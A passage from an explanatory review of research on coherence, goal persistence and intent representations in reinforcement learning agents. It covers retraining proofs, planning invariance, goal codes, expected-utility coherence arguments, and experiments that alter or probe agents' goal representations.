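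Karwowski and Douglas prove that a round of retraining never lowers the chance of success. Their proof works backwards from the last choice, where retraining moves probability towards actions that succeed more often, so the chance of success from that point can't fall. Retraining makes the same shift at each earlier choice, and the choices that follow are at least as good as before. In the first round of retraining in the race example, changing only the choice of trail would raise the success rate from 0.625 to 0.65, and the better choice on the ridge accounts for the rest of the rise to 0.85.

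The policy converges to an optimal one if the original behaviour gave every action in every state a nonzero probability. Otherwise retraining can get stuck, because it multiplies the existing probabilities, and an action that starts at zero stays at zero. The proof also assumes exact conditional probabilities and attempts of limited length. The new records must include failures as well as successes, because a network trained only on successful attempts would overestimate how often the environment produces favourable outcomes.

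When actions have predictable effects, k rounds of retraining are equivalent to conditioning the original runners once on whether the same route would succeed k times in a row. With k = 2, ridge runners pass half the time, because the upper branch always succeeds and the lower branch never does. Forest runners pass with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. The ridge's share is therefore 0.5/1.0625 = 0.471, as in round 2. This means a designer can make an agent more coherent either by retraining it or by rejecting more candidate attempts when it acts. If actions have random effects, the two methods can differ, though only slightly in the paper's example, where one action gets probability 25/61 by retraining and 7/17 by conditioning once.

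### Coherent policies that are not optimal

The last column of the table falls at first and then rises. At δ = 1, a runner who avoids the chasm has zero incoherence only when taking the ridge with probability 4/7. The success rate is then 4/7 + 3/7 × 3/4 = 25/28, or about 0.893. The perfect runner, who always takes the ridge, is less coherent because the comparison policy still takes the forest with probability 3/7. Karwowski and Douglas saw the same fall and rise in simulations. They prove that incoherence vanishes when the number of rounds grows and the temperature also falls towards zero, so the claim that retraining removes incoherence is true only under both conditions.

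A lower temperature fixes that case, but not a worse one, in which a runner always takes the forest, chooses at random there, and would walk straight into the chasm if it were ever on the ridge. Its chance of success from the ridge is zero, so avoiding the ridge is perfectly consistent with its future behaviour. Because the measure excludes states the agent never visits, the runner's incoherence is zero at every temperature, even though it succeeds only 75% of the time. Retraining will never change its behaviour, because it never tries the ridge.

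### Tests on small random problems

Karwowski and Douglas also ran experiments on 140 small random problems with 4 to 122 states. In the first, they measured how often the action that would be best if the agent acted at random afterwards differs from the truly best action. They call this "misalignment", in a sense unrelated to a designer's aims. Its correlation with the incoherence of a policy conditioned once on success was 0.395 (95% confidence interval 0.245 to 0.526). In the second, incoherence had a correlation of 0.244 (0.082 to 0.394) with an estimate of the *effective horizon*, a measure that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues developed to explain why deep reinforcement learning succeeds in some environments and fails in others. Both correlations are in the expected direction but weak. Squaring them suggests that incoherence shares about 16% of its variation with the first measure and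 6% with the second.

The third experiment applied four rounds of conditioning to each problem and compared the return with the negative of incoherence. The correlation averaged 0.978 within problems and was 0.863 when all the problems were pooled. I would not put much weight on the 0.978. Each problem supplies only a few points, performance rises each round according to the theory, and incoherence usually falls in early rounds, so almost any two such quantities would correlate strongly. In the mountain race, incoherence is already rising by round 4, and a longer run would weaken the correlation or reverse it.

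The first correlation also depends on the temperature and is only meaningful near δ = 1. All the experiments used exact tables instead of neural networks. Karwowski and Douglas suggest next training sequence models on a game such as chess, because both questions about later behaviour have exact answers there.

### Acting alike towards a goal and a waypoint

Another kind of consistency concerns near and distant goals. Suppose the robot is on square 1 of the 21-square corridor and the charger is on square 21. Square 11 lies on the way, so the robot should take the same step whether its goal input is 11 or 21. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this property *planning invariance*. If a planner picks the waypoint w for a robot in state s with goal g, the policy is invariant under that planner when

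π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

The planner must choose sensible waypoints. If it always chose square 1, a robot that always stepped left would be invariant but would never reach the charger. Myers and colleagues therefore use a planner that chooses the waypoint w to minimise d(s, w) + d(w, g), where d is a *quasimetric*, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), but may differ between the two directions. This is needed when, for example, a robot can drop off a ledge but not climb back.

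Learned distances often break the triangle inequality. A network might estimate 3 steps from the robot to a doorway and 4 from the doorway to the goal, yet 12 from the robot to the goal. The robot might then head for the doorway when told to go there, but go elsewhere when told to reach the goal behind it. The remedy is to replace 12 with 3 + 4 = 7 and repeat such corrections until none are left, as Dijkstra's algorithm does to find shortest paths. Some network architectures are designed so that their distances always obey the triangle inequality.

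Myers and colleagues prove that, for any quasimetric planner, at least one policy that always chooses the action with the shortest remaining distance is planning invariant. The proof guarantees only one because two routes may be equally short, and the policy has to break the tie the same way whether it is heading for the goal or the waypoint.

Their second theorem is more useful. If a quasimetric policy acts optimally whenever the start and goal are less than some distance apart, it acts optimally at every distance. Suppose the corridor robot acts optimally from every square for goals up to five steps away. The shortest path to a goal ten steps away passes through a waypoint five steps away. The robot takes the same step towards both, so that step must also be right for the further goal. The same argument extends the result from ten steps to twenty, which is enough to get from square 1 to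 the charger.

The theorem holds only if the robot is competent at short range *everywhere*. If the robot never learned to cross one particular square, the argument fails for any route through that square, and the theorem does not cover places the robot has never seen. A random policy is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it fails even at nearby goals, so it has no short-range competence to extend to distant ones. A policy without planning invariance can reach every goal up to some distance and fail at goals one step farther away. All optimal policies are invariant under an optimal planner, so the property is necessary for optimal behaviour, but it is not sufficient.

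In practice, each doubling of the distance introduces some error. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that survives a doubling. If η is 0.8 and the agent always reaches nearby goals, it reaches 33% of goals 32 times further away. If η is 0.5, it reaches 3%. They describe the agent's total "reach" as infinite when η is at least 0.5. This total is a sum over all distances, and the chance of reaching any particular goal still shrinks towards zero as the goal moves further away.

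The first test used a small maze and 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of start-goal pairs had a recorded path. Correcting the estimated distances to obey the triangle inequality gave almost perfect success at longer range. With neural networks, η was about 0.8 for an architecture with the inequality built in and about 0.5 for methods that used ordinary distances between vectors. Methods that were more planning invariant generally did better with distant goals. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals within 10 metres, and no method generalised perfectly beyond that distance.

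If an agent is already planning invariant, subgoals from a higher level do not change how it acts. Explicit subgoals can make behaviour more consistent only if the agent handles distant goals worse than nearby ones, as most trained agents do. Subgoals may still help an agent learn, as they did in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments.

### When a goal code merges two goals

Many hierarchical agents take their goal codes from the network that estimates value, because value estimates indicate how far away a goal is. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* that such a code can be perfect for estimating value and still leave out information the agent needs to choose an action.

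For example, suppose the corridor robot is on square 3, with the door on square 1 and the charger on square 5. Both goals are two steps away, so with γ = 0.9 both have the value 0.9. If the goal code is the distance, |s − g|, it determines the value exactly, but it equals 2 for both goals. One goal requires a step left and the other a step right, so a policy that receives only the square and the code can only guess which way to go. The signed difference, s − g, is 2 for the door and −2 for the charger, so a policy that receives it can choose the correct direction.

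If the robot guesses wrongly and steps onto square 4, the distance to the door is 3, while the distance to the charger would be 1, so the robot can tell its goal from the code and turns round. But when it gets back to square 3, it has to guess again. On average it takes four steps to reach a goal two steps away. It always arrives eventually, and its goal never changes, yet to an observer it would seem to keep changing its mind. Poor goal persistence can therefore come from how a designer encodes the goal.

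Hyeon and colleagues state the general result in terms of information. Let S be the state, G the goal, Z the code, V the best achievable value and A the optimal action. The *action-sufficiency gap* is

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z),

the amount that knowing the full goal would still tell us about the right action once we know the state and the code. A code is *action-sufficient* if the gap is zero. The gap sets a limit on performance that no amount of data or training can remove, because the average divergence between the optimal policy and any policy that uses the code equals the policy's own modelling error plus Δ_A.

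A code is *value-sufficient* if the state and the code together determine the value. For such a code, the proof shows that

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

This holds because the state and code already determine V, so conditioning on V as well changes nothing. The first term is then all the information the goal could give about the action among goals of equal value, and the second is the part of that information the code preserves. Value-sufficiency does not guarantee that the second term is large. If the robot is on square 3 and the door and charger are equally likely, the first term is one bit. The distance code preserves none of it, so the gap is one bit, while the signed code preserves all of it, so the gap is zero.

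This argument depends on the code using the current state as well as the goal. A code built from the goal alone cannot merge two goals and still give the right value from every state. For instance, the door and charger are equally far from square 3 but not from square 4. The dual goal representation described earlier avoids this problem because it lists distances from every state. Hyeon and colleagues object that such a code has to keep every detail of the goal, including irrelevant ones. But their proof assumes that any two distinct goals are some distance apart, so it does not apply if two photographs of the same scene count as the same goal.

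The researchers checked the theory in a 4-by-4 grid with a red cube and a blue cube. An agent moves around, picks up cubes and puts them down, and each goal names a cube and a destination. The grid has 4,352 reachable states and 32 goals, few enough to compute every optimal action and information gap exactly. The researchers tested 2,000 randomly generated codes and four hand-made ones. For each code, the agent's policy averaged the optimal actions for all goals that shared the code.

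| Hand-made code | What it keeps | Value information lost | Action information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Relative positions of agent, cube and destination | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | Directions only | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances | Distances only | 0 | 0.08 |
| Value | The optimal value only | 0 | 0.23 |

Success correlated much more closely with the last column than with the one before it. Agents with the signs code tended to succeed even though they could not tell how far they had to go, while those with the value code often failed. Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge that the exact correlations would depend on which random codes are generated, but a single value-sufficient code that fails is enough to show that value sufficiency does not guarantee success.

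The same problem occurs in larger simulations, where a robot arm rearranges cubes. Hyeon and colleagues replaced the value-based code in a hierarchical agent with one trained alongside the low-level policy that uses it. They prove that if this policy's training loss is within ε of the best possible, Δ_A is at most ε. The success rate rose from 16% to 41% with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% with four. A non-hierarchical method still did best with two cubes, with a success rate of 69%, against 42% for the new code.

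An agent that passes the entire subgoal to the low level, instead of a code for it, loses no information about actions, but it succeeded only 23% of the time with three cubes. The high level has to predict the subgoal, and raw subgoals contain a lot of irrelevant detail that is hard to predict. A hierarchical agent therefore needs more from its goal code than action sufficiency.

### Consistent choice and what it leaves open

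The results so far take the goal as fixed. Preference consistency concerns choices *between* outcomes, and its standard mathematics is expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, one can give each outcome a numerical score, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest average score. The conditions are as follows:

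- The agent can compare any two options.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of a third option does not reverse this.

Suppose a robot maximises its expected score, and it scores the charger 1, the door 0.6 and the window 0. It must prefer the door to a 50/50 gamble between the charger and the window, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. It must also prefer a gamble with a 70% chance of the charger and a 30% chance of the window to the door, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. A robot with both of these preferences reversed cannot be maximising any expected score of this kind, because the door would have to score both more than 0.7 and less than 0.5.

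According to coherence arguments, breaking such rules also leaves an agent worse off. The robot described earlier, for example, has preferences among the charger, the door and the window that run in a circle. If it will pay a small fee for each swap it prefers, three swaps bring it back to where it started with less money. It loses this money only if somebody offers those swaps.

Some writers on AI argue further that a sufficiently capable system will therefore be *goal-directed*, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature can be given a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each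 situation, and it then maximises that function perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, noting that whatever history we see, the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the objection that maximising a utility function does not imply being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. According to the comment, this argument is sound but misses an important connection between maximising utility and being goal-directed. I agree that it is sound, and I think it mainly shows how much depends on what counts as an outcome.

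For example, if the outcomes are just the three places, no set of scores fits the choices of the robot with circular preferences. But if we count "the charger when the alternative was the door" and "the charger when the alternative was the window" as separate outcomes, we can give a high score to every option the robot picks and a low one to every option it rejects. Its preferences are then no longer circular, and no choices it made could show it to be inconsistent.

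Restricting what utility may depend on therefore lets the theory rule out some behaviour, such as circular choices if utility can depend only on where the robot ends up. Under that restriction, the twitching creature no longer gets credit for each twitch, and it counts as a maximiser only if its twitching leads to places with high utility. But the restriction also excludes some sensible preferences that depend on history. For example, a person who promised to meet a friend at the window has a reason to go there that does not apply to someone who made no promise. Even with a restriction, an agent can be consistent without pursuing a goal ambitiously. A robot that is indifferent between all three places satisfies every condition but has no reason to move.

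The designer of a goal-conditioned agent specifies the possible goals before observing its behaviour, which provides a natural restriction. An investigator can offer the agent pairs of those goals and check whether its choices are circular, as researchers have done with the trained agents discussed later. But this test requires an agent that chooses between goals. If a user supplies the goal, the policy π(a | s, g) contains no preference between the charger and the door, so it can neither satisfy nor violate the conditions on that choice.

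## Experiments that alter the goal or intent representation

Hyeon and colleagues proved that a goal code can leave out information an agent needs, but the proof does not establish how much a typical agent would gain from a better code. Sakib and colleagues used the most direct way to find out, which is to change the code and keep everything else the same.

### An exact goal code

In a simulated maze, a program can count the exact number of steps from each landmark to every cell. One experiment used these counts in place of the learned distances in a dual goal representation, and kept the data, networks and learning algorithm the same.

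The agents learned *offline*, using only a fixed collection of recorded movements. Sakib and colleagues used two algorithms. GCIVL learns a value function, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. CRL learns a contrastive code, then favours actions that score well under it while staying close to the recorded ones. Each trained agent steered a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid towards five test goals, with 50 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

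| Maze and body | Algorithm | Learned code | Exact code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, point | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Large, point | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Medium, ant | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Large, ant | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Medium, humanoid | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | +6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
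| Medium, point | CRL | 37.8 | 57.4 | +19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Large, point | CRL | 35.4 | 43.0 | +7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Medium, ant | CRL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Large, ant | CRL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

In six of the nine comparisons the interval includes zero. The exact code did better in two of the others and worse in one. Some of the intervals are so wide that they provide little evidence either way. With CRL in the large point maze, for example, the effect of the exact code could plausibly be anywhere from a 19-point loss to a 34-point gain. The large ant maze with CRL is more informative, because eight training runs per code make a gain of more than about two points unlikely.

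### Corrupting the code

The learned code might already have been good enough, in which case perfecting it would change little. Sakib and colleagues therefore also damaged the exact code to see when performance would suffer. They replaced each distance φᵢ(g), from landmark i to goal g, with

φ̃ᵢ(g) = max(0, φᵢ(g) + σεᵢ,g),

where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. They drew the noise once and kept it for the whole of training, so each goal had a wrong but stable code. One version added noise to every distance. The other, "far-field" version added it only to the furthest quarter.

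To measure the damage, they used the corrupted code to estimate the distance to each goal by the shortest route through a landmark, then checked whether the estimates still ranked the goals correctly from near to far. In the six-square maze described earlier, with landmarks C and E, the exact codes are [2, 4] for A and [3, 1] for D. Suppose the noise changes them to [1, 3] and [4, 3]. A robot on F is one step from each landmark, so it would estimate a distance of 2 to A and 4 to D. The true distances are 3 and 2, so the noise has reversed their order.

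In the large ant maze, the strongest far-field noise left nearby goals in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Among the furthest quarter of goals, the correlation fell from 1.00 to −0.41, so the more distant ones tended to look closer. Success fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL. Across all sixteen corrupted settings in this maze, average success stayed within 7.6 points of its level with the uncorrupted code, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

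Sakib and colleagues then removed the distances and gave each cell a list of random numbers as its code. GCIVL reached 31.9% with this code, compared with 30.0% with the exact one and 32.2% with the learned one. This fits action sufficiency. Random numbers contain no geometry, but they give every cell its own label, and the network can learn from the recorded movements how to reach the cell with that label. In the small example, [1, 3] describes A's location poorly but still distinguishes A from D. A random label would be useless for a cell that never served as a goal in training, because the label has no relation to those of neighbouring cells.

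An exception to this pattern is CRL in the large point maze, where success fell from 43.0% with the exact code to between 14.7% and 31.5% with far-field noise. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to chance, since scores in this maze varied a lot and each corrupted setting had only two training runs. That may be right, but all four corrupted settings did worse than the exact code, so a real effect is still possible.

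### Helping the agent locate itself

GCIVL's success in the large ant maze was 39.6 points higher when Sakib and colleagues used the random code to describe the agent's current cell than when they used it to describe the goal.

One likely reason is that coordinates can be a poor way to represent the agent's position, as well as its goal. In the six-square maze, a robot heading for A must go left from B but right from E, which is just across the wall from B. A network whose output changes smoothly with the coordinates will tend to choose similar actions in both places. The problem is worse for the ant, because only two of the 29 numbers it observes give its position. Separate codes for neighbouring cells make them much easier to tell apart.

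Cell codes require a map of the maze, so Sakib and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't. They took 128 random combinations of the agent's two coordinates and added the sine and cosine of each to its observation. This raised success in the large ant maze from 32.2% to 83.9% and roughly doubled it in the humanoid maze. Agents that received the raw goal also improved, from 15.7% to 71.0%. The learned goal code added another 12.9 points, so goal codes still helped once the agent could locate itself. Widening the network didn't help, and rescaling the coordinates cut success to 7.1%. Sakib and colleagues could not fully explain why making positions easier to distinguish helps so much.

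The effect of goal-code accuracy also depends on how the network combines its inputs. The standard design appends the goal code to the state. Sakib and colleagues also tried *cross-attention*, in which the current state determines how much weight each entry of the goal code gets. With cross-attention in both the policy and the value network, agents in the large ant maze reached 63.2% with the exact code and 36.1% with the learned one, a gap of 27 points. A more accurate goal code can therefore help a network that is able to use it, and the finding that accuracy hardly matters applies to the standard design.

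It also applies only to offline navigation with numerical coordinates. An offline agent never gathers its own data, so these experiments could not test whether a goal code improves exploration. The random codes already identified the goal's location, which an agent given a photograph would first have to work out. The exact distances were available only because the mazes were deterministic and their layouts known. Even the state-side gains disappeared in the point mazes, where coordinates already make up most of the observation, and did not carry over to manipulation.

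These comparisons measured only success. An ant that turned back five times before arriving counts the same as one that went straight there, so the experiments did not test any of the three senses of coherence.

### A goal code that changes with the state

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, reported a large gain from changing the goal code in the same ant maze. Their module adjusts a dual goal code at every step to suit the agent's current state, and is designed to emphasise how that state still differs from the goal. With GCIVL, success rose from 28% to 82% in the large ant maze and from 3% to 62% in a large humanoid maze. The average over 13 tasks rose from 41% to 55%.

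This only appears to contradict the finding that goal codes hardly matter. When Lei and colleagues removed the part that emphasises differences, success in the large ant maze stayed at 85.4%, the same as for the full module in that set of runs. Another variant, which compressed the state into a single unit and so left the attention mechanism nothing to choose between, still reached 77.3%. They acknowledge that the mechanism they named the method after does not produce the gain.

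The results of Sakib and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the module mainly gives the policy a second source of information about where the agent is. The two methods reached almost the same success rate, 82% and 84%, with the same algorithm in the same maze. Sakib and colleagues also found that cross-attention gained 23.2 points by itself. When the agent already had a code for its current cell, the gain was only 8.9 points and was not distinguishable from zero. If the module of Lei and colleagues works the same way, adding it to an agent that already has the sine and cosine features should help little, which would be simple to test.

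The module also lowered success on some tasks, from 60% to 35% at rearranging two cubes and from 72% to 59% on a task with several household-style objects. Part of the problem was a normalisation step that erased the overall size of the goal code, which the base method uses to calculate distance. Moving or removing that step recovered about 8 of the 25 points lost with the cubes.

These are again success rates, so they provide no evidence about coherence. The module also recalculates the adjusted code at every step, so the code is not a lasting intention.

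### Intents learned from a teacher

A robot's instructions often leave out its immediate aim. "Put the carrot on the plate", for example, doesn't mention that the robot must first grasp the carrot. In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) trained vision-language-action models to represent such short-term aims explicitly. These models turn a camera image and a written instruction into motor commands. They learn by imitating demonstrations, so this is evidence about imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning.

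During training, a separate vision-language model, the teacher, processes about 1.6 seconds of a demonstration and infers what that segment achieves. The robot's network learns to reproduce the teacher's internal state from the current image, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. It stores the result in eight vectors halfway through the part of the network that produces actions. The later layers use these vectors to choose actions and to predict what the scene will look like and what purpose the movement serves. After training, the network forms the intent without the teacher.

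On four simulated tabletop tasks, this raised average success from 64.3% to 84.7%. Most of the gain came from one task, putting an aubergine in a basket, where success rose from 36% to 96%. The other three tasks improved by 7.1 points on average. Success rose less elsewhere, from 64.1% to 70.3% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks and from 62.0% to 68.7% with physical robot arms.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the trained network used its intent vectors. When they replaced all eight with zeros, average success on the tabletop tasks dropped from 85.5% to 45.5%.

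### Dependence and benefit

The network depended on its intent, but this doesn't show that having an intent made it better. Lee and colleagues had trained the network to depend on it. In half the training updates, they blocked the later layers from receiving the image and instruction directly, so this information could reach them only through the intent vectors. They also penalised the network unless swapping in another example's intent made its predictions worse.

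The network that lost its intent succeeded in 45.5% of attempts, while a network that never had one succeeded in 61.5%. The first network seems to have learned to rely on its intent during training. Similarly, suppose a corridor robot can learn its goal from a sign on the wall or from a number in its memory. If its designer hides the sign in half of the training attempts, the robot will come to rely on the number. Erasing the number will then confuse it even when the sign is visible, although a robot trained with only the sign would have no trouble.

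Seeing the benefit requires comparing networks trained with an intent to networks trained without one. Lee and colleagues trained several such networks and tested each on 200 attempts at the tabletop tasks.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| No intent | 61.5 |
| Extra vectors with no teacher's intent to reproduce | 57.0 |
| Extra vectors that predict the future image | 68.0 |
| Intent, without the predictions of outcome and purpose | 76.0 |
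| Full method | 85.5 |
| Full method without blocking the direct inputs | 70.0 |
| Full method without the penalty for swapped intents | 74.0 |
| Full method without either | 65.5 |

Adding extra vectors alone did not help. The best estimate of the teacher's contribution is 17 points, the difference between the version with only the extra vectors and the full method without the swapping penalty. These two versions differ only in whether the network had to match the teacher's intent.

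But the last row is only four points above the network with no intent, a difference of eight attempts out of 200 that could easily be chance. So the teacher's intent seems to help much only if training also makes the network act on it. This explains why deleting the intent was so damaging, and a designer who wants the benefit may have to accept a network that depends on the intent.

The choice of teacher also mattered. With another vision-language model as the teacher, success fell to 54.5%, worse than with no intent. That model's internal states hardly varied between examples, so the robot could learn little from them.

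### Swapping the objective or the stage

Researchers can learn more by replacing an intent than by deleting it, because they can compare edits that differ only in content. Lee and colleagues identified the part of the representation that distinguished the four tasks and overwrote it at every step. The robot succeeded 84.5% of the time with the pattern for its own task, 45.2% with a pattern from another task, and 1.0% with random noise. The edits changed both the intent vectors and the network's predictions of outcome and purpose, so the result applies to the whole pathway rather than the intent alone.

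Even with the wrong objective, the robot completed its own task in nearly half of the attempts, probably in part because the later layers receive the instruction and image directly after training. The intent strongly influences the robot's behavior but falls short of an intention in Bratman's sense, which would settle what the robot does.

They also overwrote the part that tracked the task's progress. Keeping it at an early stage reduced success to 7.3%, and the robot would hover over the carrot without grasping it. Success fell to 5.5% when they kept it at a late stage, and in the spoon task the robot moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper, as if it were already holding the spoon.

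The representation contains both an objective, which should stay the same, and a stage, which has to change. Freezing it to make the robot more persistent would preserve the objective but also keep the robot stuck at one stage of the task. As built, the robot recalculates its intent every time it chooses an action, and Lee and colleagues list its inability to maintain an intent as a limitation.

They measured success and, with the physical arms, how many attempts reached each stage. The stage counts are the closest these experiments come to testing persistence. In one task the robot had to fetch a cube, place it in the centre, then fetch a second cube and stack it on top. Each model made 50 attempts:

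| Stage reached | Without intent | With intent |
|---|---|---|
| First cube fetched | 48 | 48 |
| First cube centred | 45 | 46 |
| Second cube fetched | 41 | 43 |
| Second cube stacked | 37 | 40 |

Lee and colleagues call this difference of three attempts the clearest real-world evidence that their method helps the robot move from one stage to the next. The gain was larger in another task, storing an object in a drawer, but there the intent seems to have helped the robot grasp the object, with little effect on whether it then finished the task. Without an intent, the robot grasped the object 25 times and finished 12 times; with one, it grasped the object 35 times and finished 18 times. Once it had grasped the object, it finished about half the time in both cases (48% and 51%).

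### Intent as a displacement

Sun, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Isomorphic Intent-to-Action Learning for Search-Free World Models*, define intent as the change the agent wants to bring about. Their system, INTACT, encodes camera images as vectors and subtracts the current one from the goal:

m = z_goal − z_now.

If each corridor square were encoded as just its number, a robot on square 3 would have the intent 5 − 3 = 2 for the charger on square 5 and 1 − 3 = −2 for the door on square 1. A network receives the current state, the intent, the product of the two and the previous action, and outputs the next short block of actions.

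This network learns from two kinds of intent, both taken from recorded behaviour. A *goal intent* points from the current image to one several steps later. A *local intent* points to the next image, so it describes the change that the recorded action caused. Suppose the recorded robot stepped right from square 3 to square 4 on its way to square 5. The goal intent is 2, the local intent is 1, and the correct action for both is "step right". The network learns from local intents which actions produce which changes. A live agent can't use local intents because the next image isn't available until after it acts, so it uses goal intents instead.

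Sun and colleagues started with a model that learns to predict the effects of actions and chooses actions by searching through thousands of possible sequences. They compared several versions that shared one image encoder on four simulated tasks: pushing a block, moving a cube, reaching with a jointed arm and navigating between two rooms.

| Training | How it chooses actions | Average success (%) |
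|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Search | 66.2 |
| Adds local intents | Directly | 56.7 |
| Adds goal intents | Directly | 80.6 |
| Adds both | Directly | 89.4 |
| Adds both, with the goal intent divided by the time remaining | Directly | 76.4 |

The gain from 80.6% to 89.4% comes from practising on local intents as well, since both versions know the goal and choose actions directly. Learning both kinds of intent in one network evidently helps too. In an earlier experiment on the pushing task, using separate networks lowered performance by 5.67 points, and by 4.00 points even when the networks had twice the capacity.

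The 23-point gain over the original model is harder to interpret because that comparison also replaces the search with a direct choice of action. When Sun and colleagues switched off the intent network and used the same search for both models, the gap shrank to four points (70.1% against 66.2%). Most of the gain therefore comes from turning the goal directly into an action, which also takes a few milliseconds instead of about 1.5 seconds.

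Some of the success rates are also too high. Sun and colleagues ran a stricter evaluation of the models trained separately on each task, which excluded attempts that began with the goal already achieved and fixed scoring faults in two tasks. Average success fell from 95.3% to 83.3%, and success for the jointed arm fell from 97.7% to 49.6%. Choosing directly still did better than searching, which reached 65.5%.

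INTACT's intent contains only information already in the current state and the goal, and the agent recalculates it after every block of actions. The experiments measured success and speed, so again they didn't test any sense of coherence.

The gains reported for *DAGR*, *Act with Intent* and INTACT are compatible with the null result in the mazes, where Sakib and colleagues changed only the goal code. The other three methods also changed how the network handles the current state, and *Act with Intent* and INTACT added a new training signal. None of the three shows that a better description of the goal would have been enough on its own.

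### Why subgoals help

Earlier research on hierarchical agents faced the same difficulty of separating causes. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Ofir Nachum and colleagues tested several proposed benefits of subgoals separately and concluded that most of the advantage came from better exploration rather than from easier learning or the hierarchy itself. Simpler agents that used only the improved exploration did about as well. One of these methods used no subgoals. It trained several ordinary policies and randomly picked one to control the agent for a number of steps before switching to another. Staying with one policy for a while was enough to stop the agent's movements from cancelling out.

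Exploration cannot fully explain the benefit of subgoals in offline learning, where agents learn from fixed recordings and don't explore. Sakib and colleagues note that hierarchical methods still do better than their own offline method in the hardest mazes. Kobayashi and colleagues' comparison also suggests that exploration isn't the whole explanation, because their agent without lasting subgoals could not learn even from its early successes. Neither result shows whether subgoals make an agent's choices more consistent after training.

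### What it would take to measure consistency

Suppose two robots each make ten attempts from each of ten starting squares, and both succeed in 50 of their 100 attempts. The first always succeeds from five of the squares and always fails from the rest. The second succeeds half the time from every square. Two attempts by the first robot from the same square always have the same result, while two independent attempts by the second agree only half the time. An investigator could detect this difference by repeating attempts from each square and recording the results for each square separately.

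Sun and colleagues came close to collecting such data when they ran INTACT and the search-based model from the same 300 starting positions in the cube task. INTACT succeeded in 97 cases where the search failed, and failed in only two where the search succeeded. Running INTACT twice from each position would have shown how consistent it was across runs.

Recording outcomes over repeated attempts would still not reveal wavering in an agent that always reaches its goal eventually. To measure goal persistence, an investigator would have to record the agent's route and count how often it turns away from a goal that is still reachable and worth reaching. The most useful experiment would compare two copies of the same trained agent, one that keeps its subgoal until a stopping rule fires and one that chooses again at every step. If the first turned away less often in attempts where both succeeded,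 that would be evidence that commitment makes behaviour more persistent, separately from any effect on success.

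## Evidence from inside trained networks

Designers built intents into the robots in *Act with Intent* and INTACT. Most reinforcement learning agents have no built-in module for intents, and researchers have looked inside some of them to see whether training produces one anyway. Kobayashi and colleagues found subgoals in a network that had only learned to predict experts' next actions. The networks discussed here mostly learned from reward instead, without a goal code as input.

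### Reading a network and editing it

At each step, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe*, which Kobayashi and colleagues used to find the subgoals, predicts a fact from those numbers. For each possible answer k, it multiplies each activation in g by the matching weight in wₖ and adds up the results, which gives the score lₖ = wₖ · g. The probe then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the probe's weights on examples whose answers they know, leaving the network unchanged, and then test the probe on new examples.

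Suppose a layer in the corridor robot's network has two activations, g = (2, 1), and the probe has learned the weights (1, −1) for "charger" and (−1, 1) for "door". The scores are 2 − 1 = 1 for the charger and −2 + 1 = −1 for the door, so the probe predicts "charger".

The probe could predict the goal correctly even if the network doesn't represent it. A complicated probe might compute the goal itself from other information in the activations, which is why researchers keep probes simple. The observation might also reveal the goal. If a lamp lights up at whichever end the robot is supposed to visit, a probe trained on the camera image will do as well as one trained on the activations. Careful researchers therefore also train a probe on the raw observation as a baseline.

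A network can carry information that it never uses, so researchers also need an *intervention*, which changes the activations to test whether they affect behaviour. Adding the door's weights to g gives (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 2). The probe now outputs "door", and the robot should turn round if it uses those numbers. Almost any large disturbance can change what a robot does, so this test also needs a control, such as an edit of the same size in a random direction. Researchers can also copy activations from a different situation or set them to zero.

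### A maze network with two targets

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examines a network that receives an image of a maze and chooses a direction. During training, a piece of cheese always lay near the top-right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

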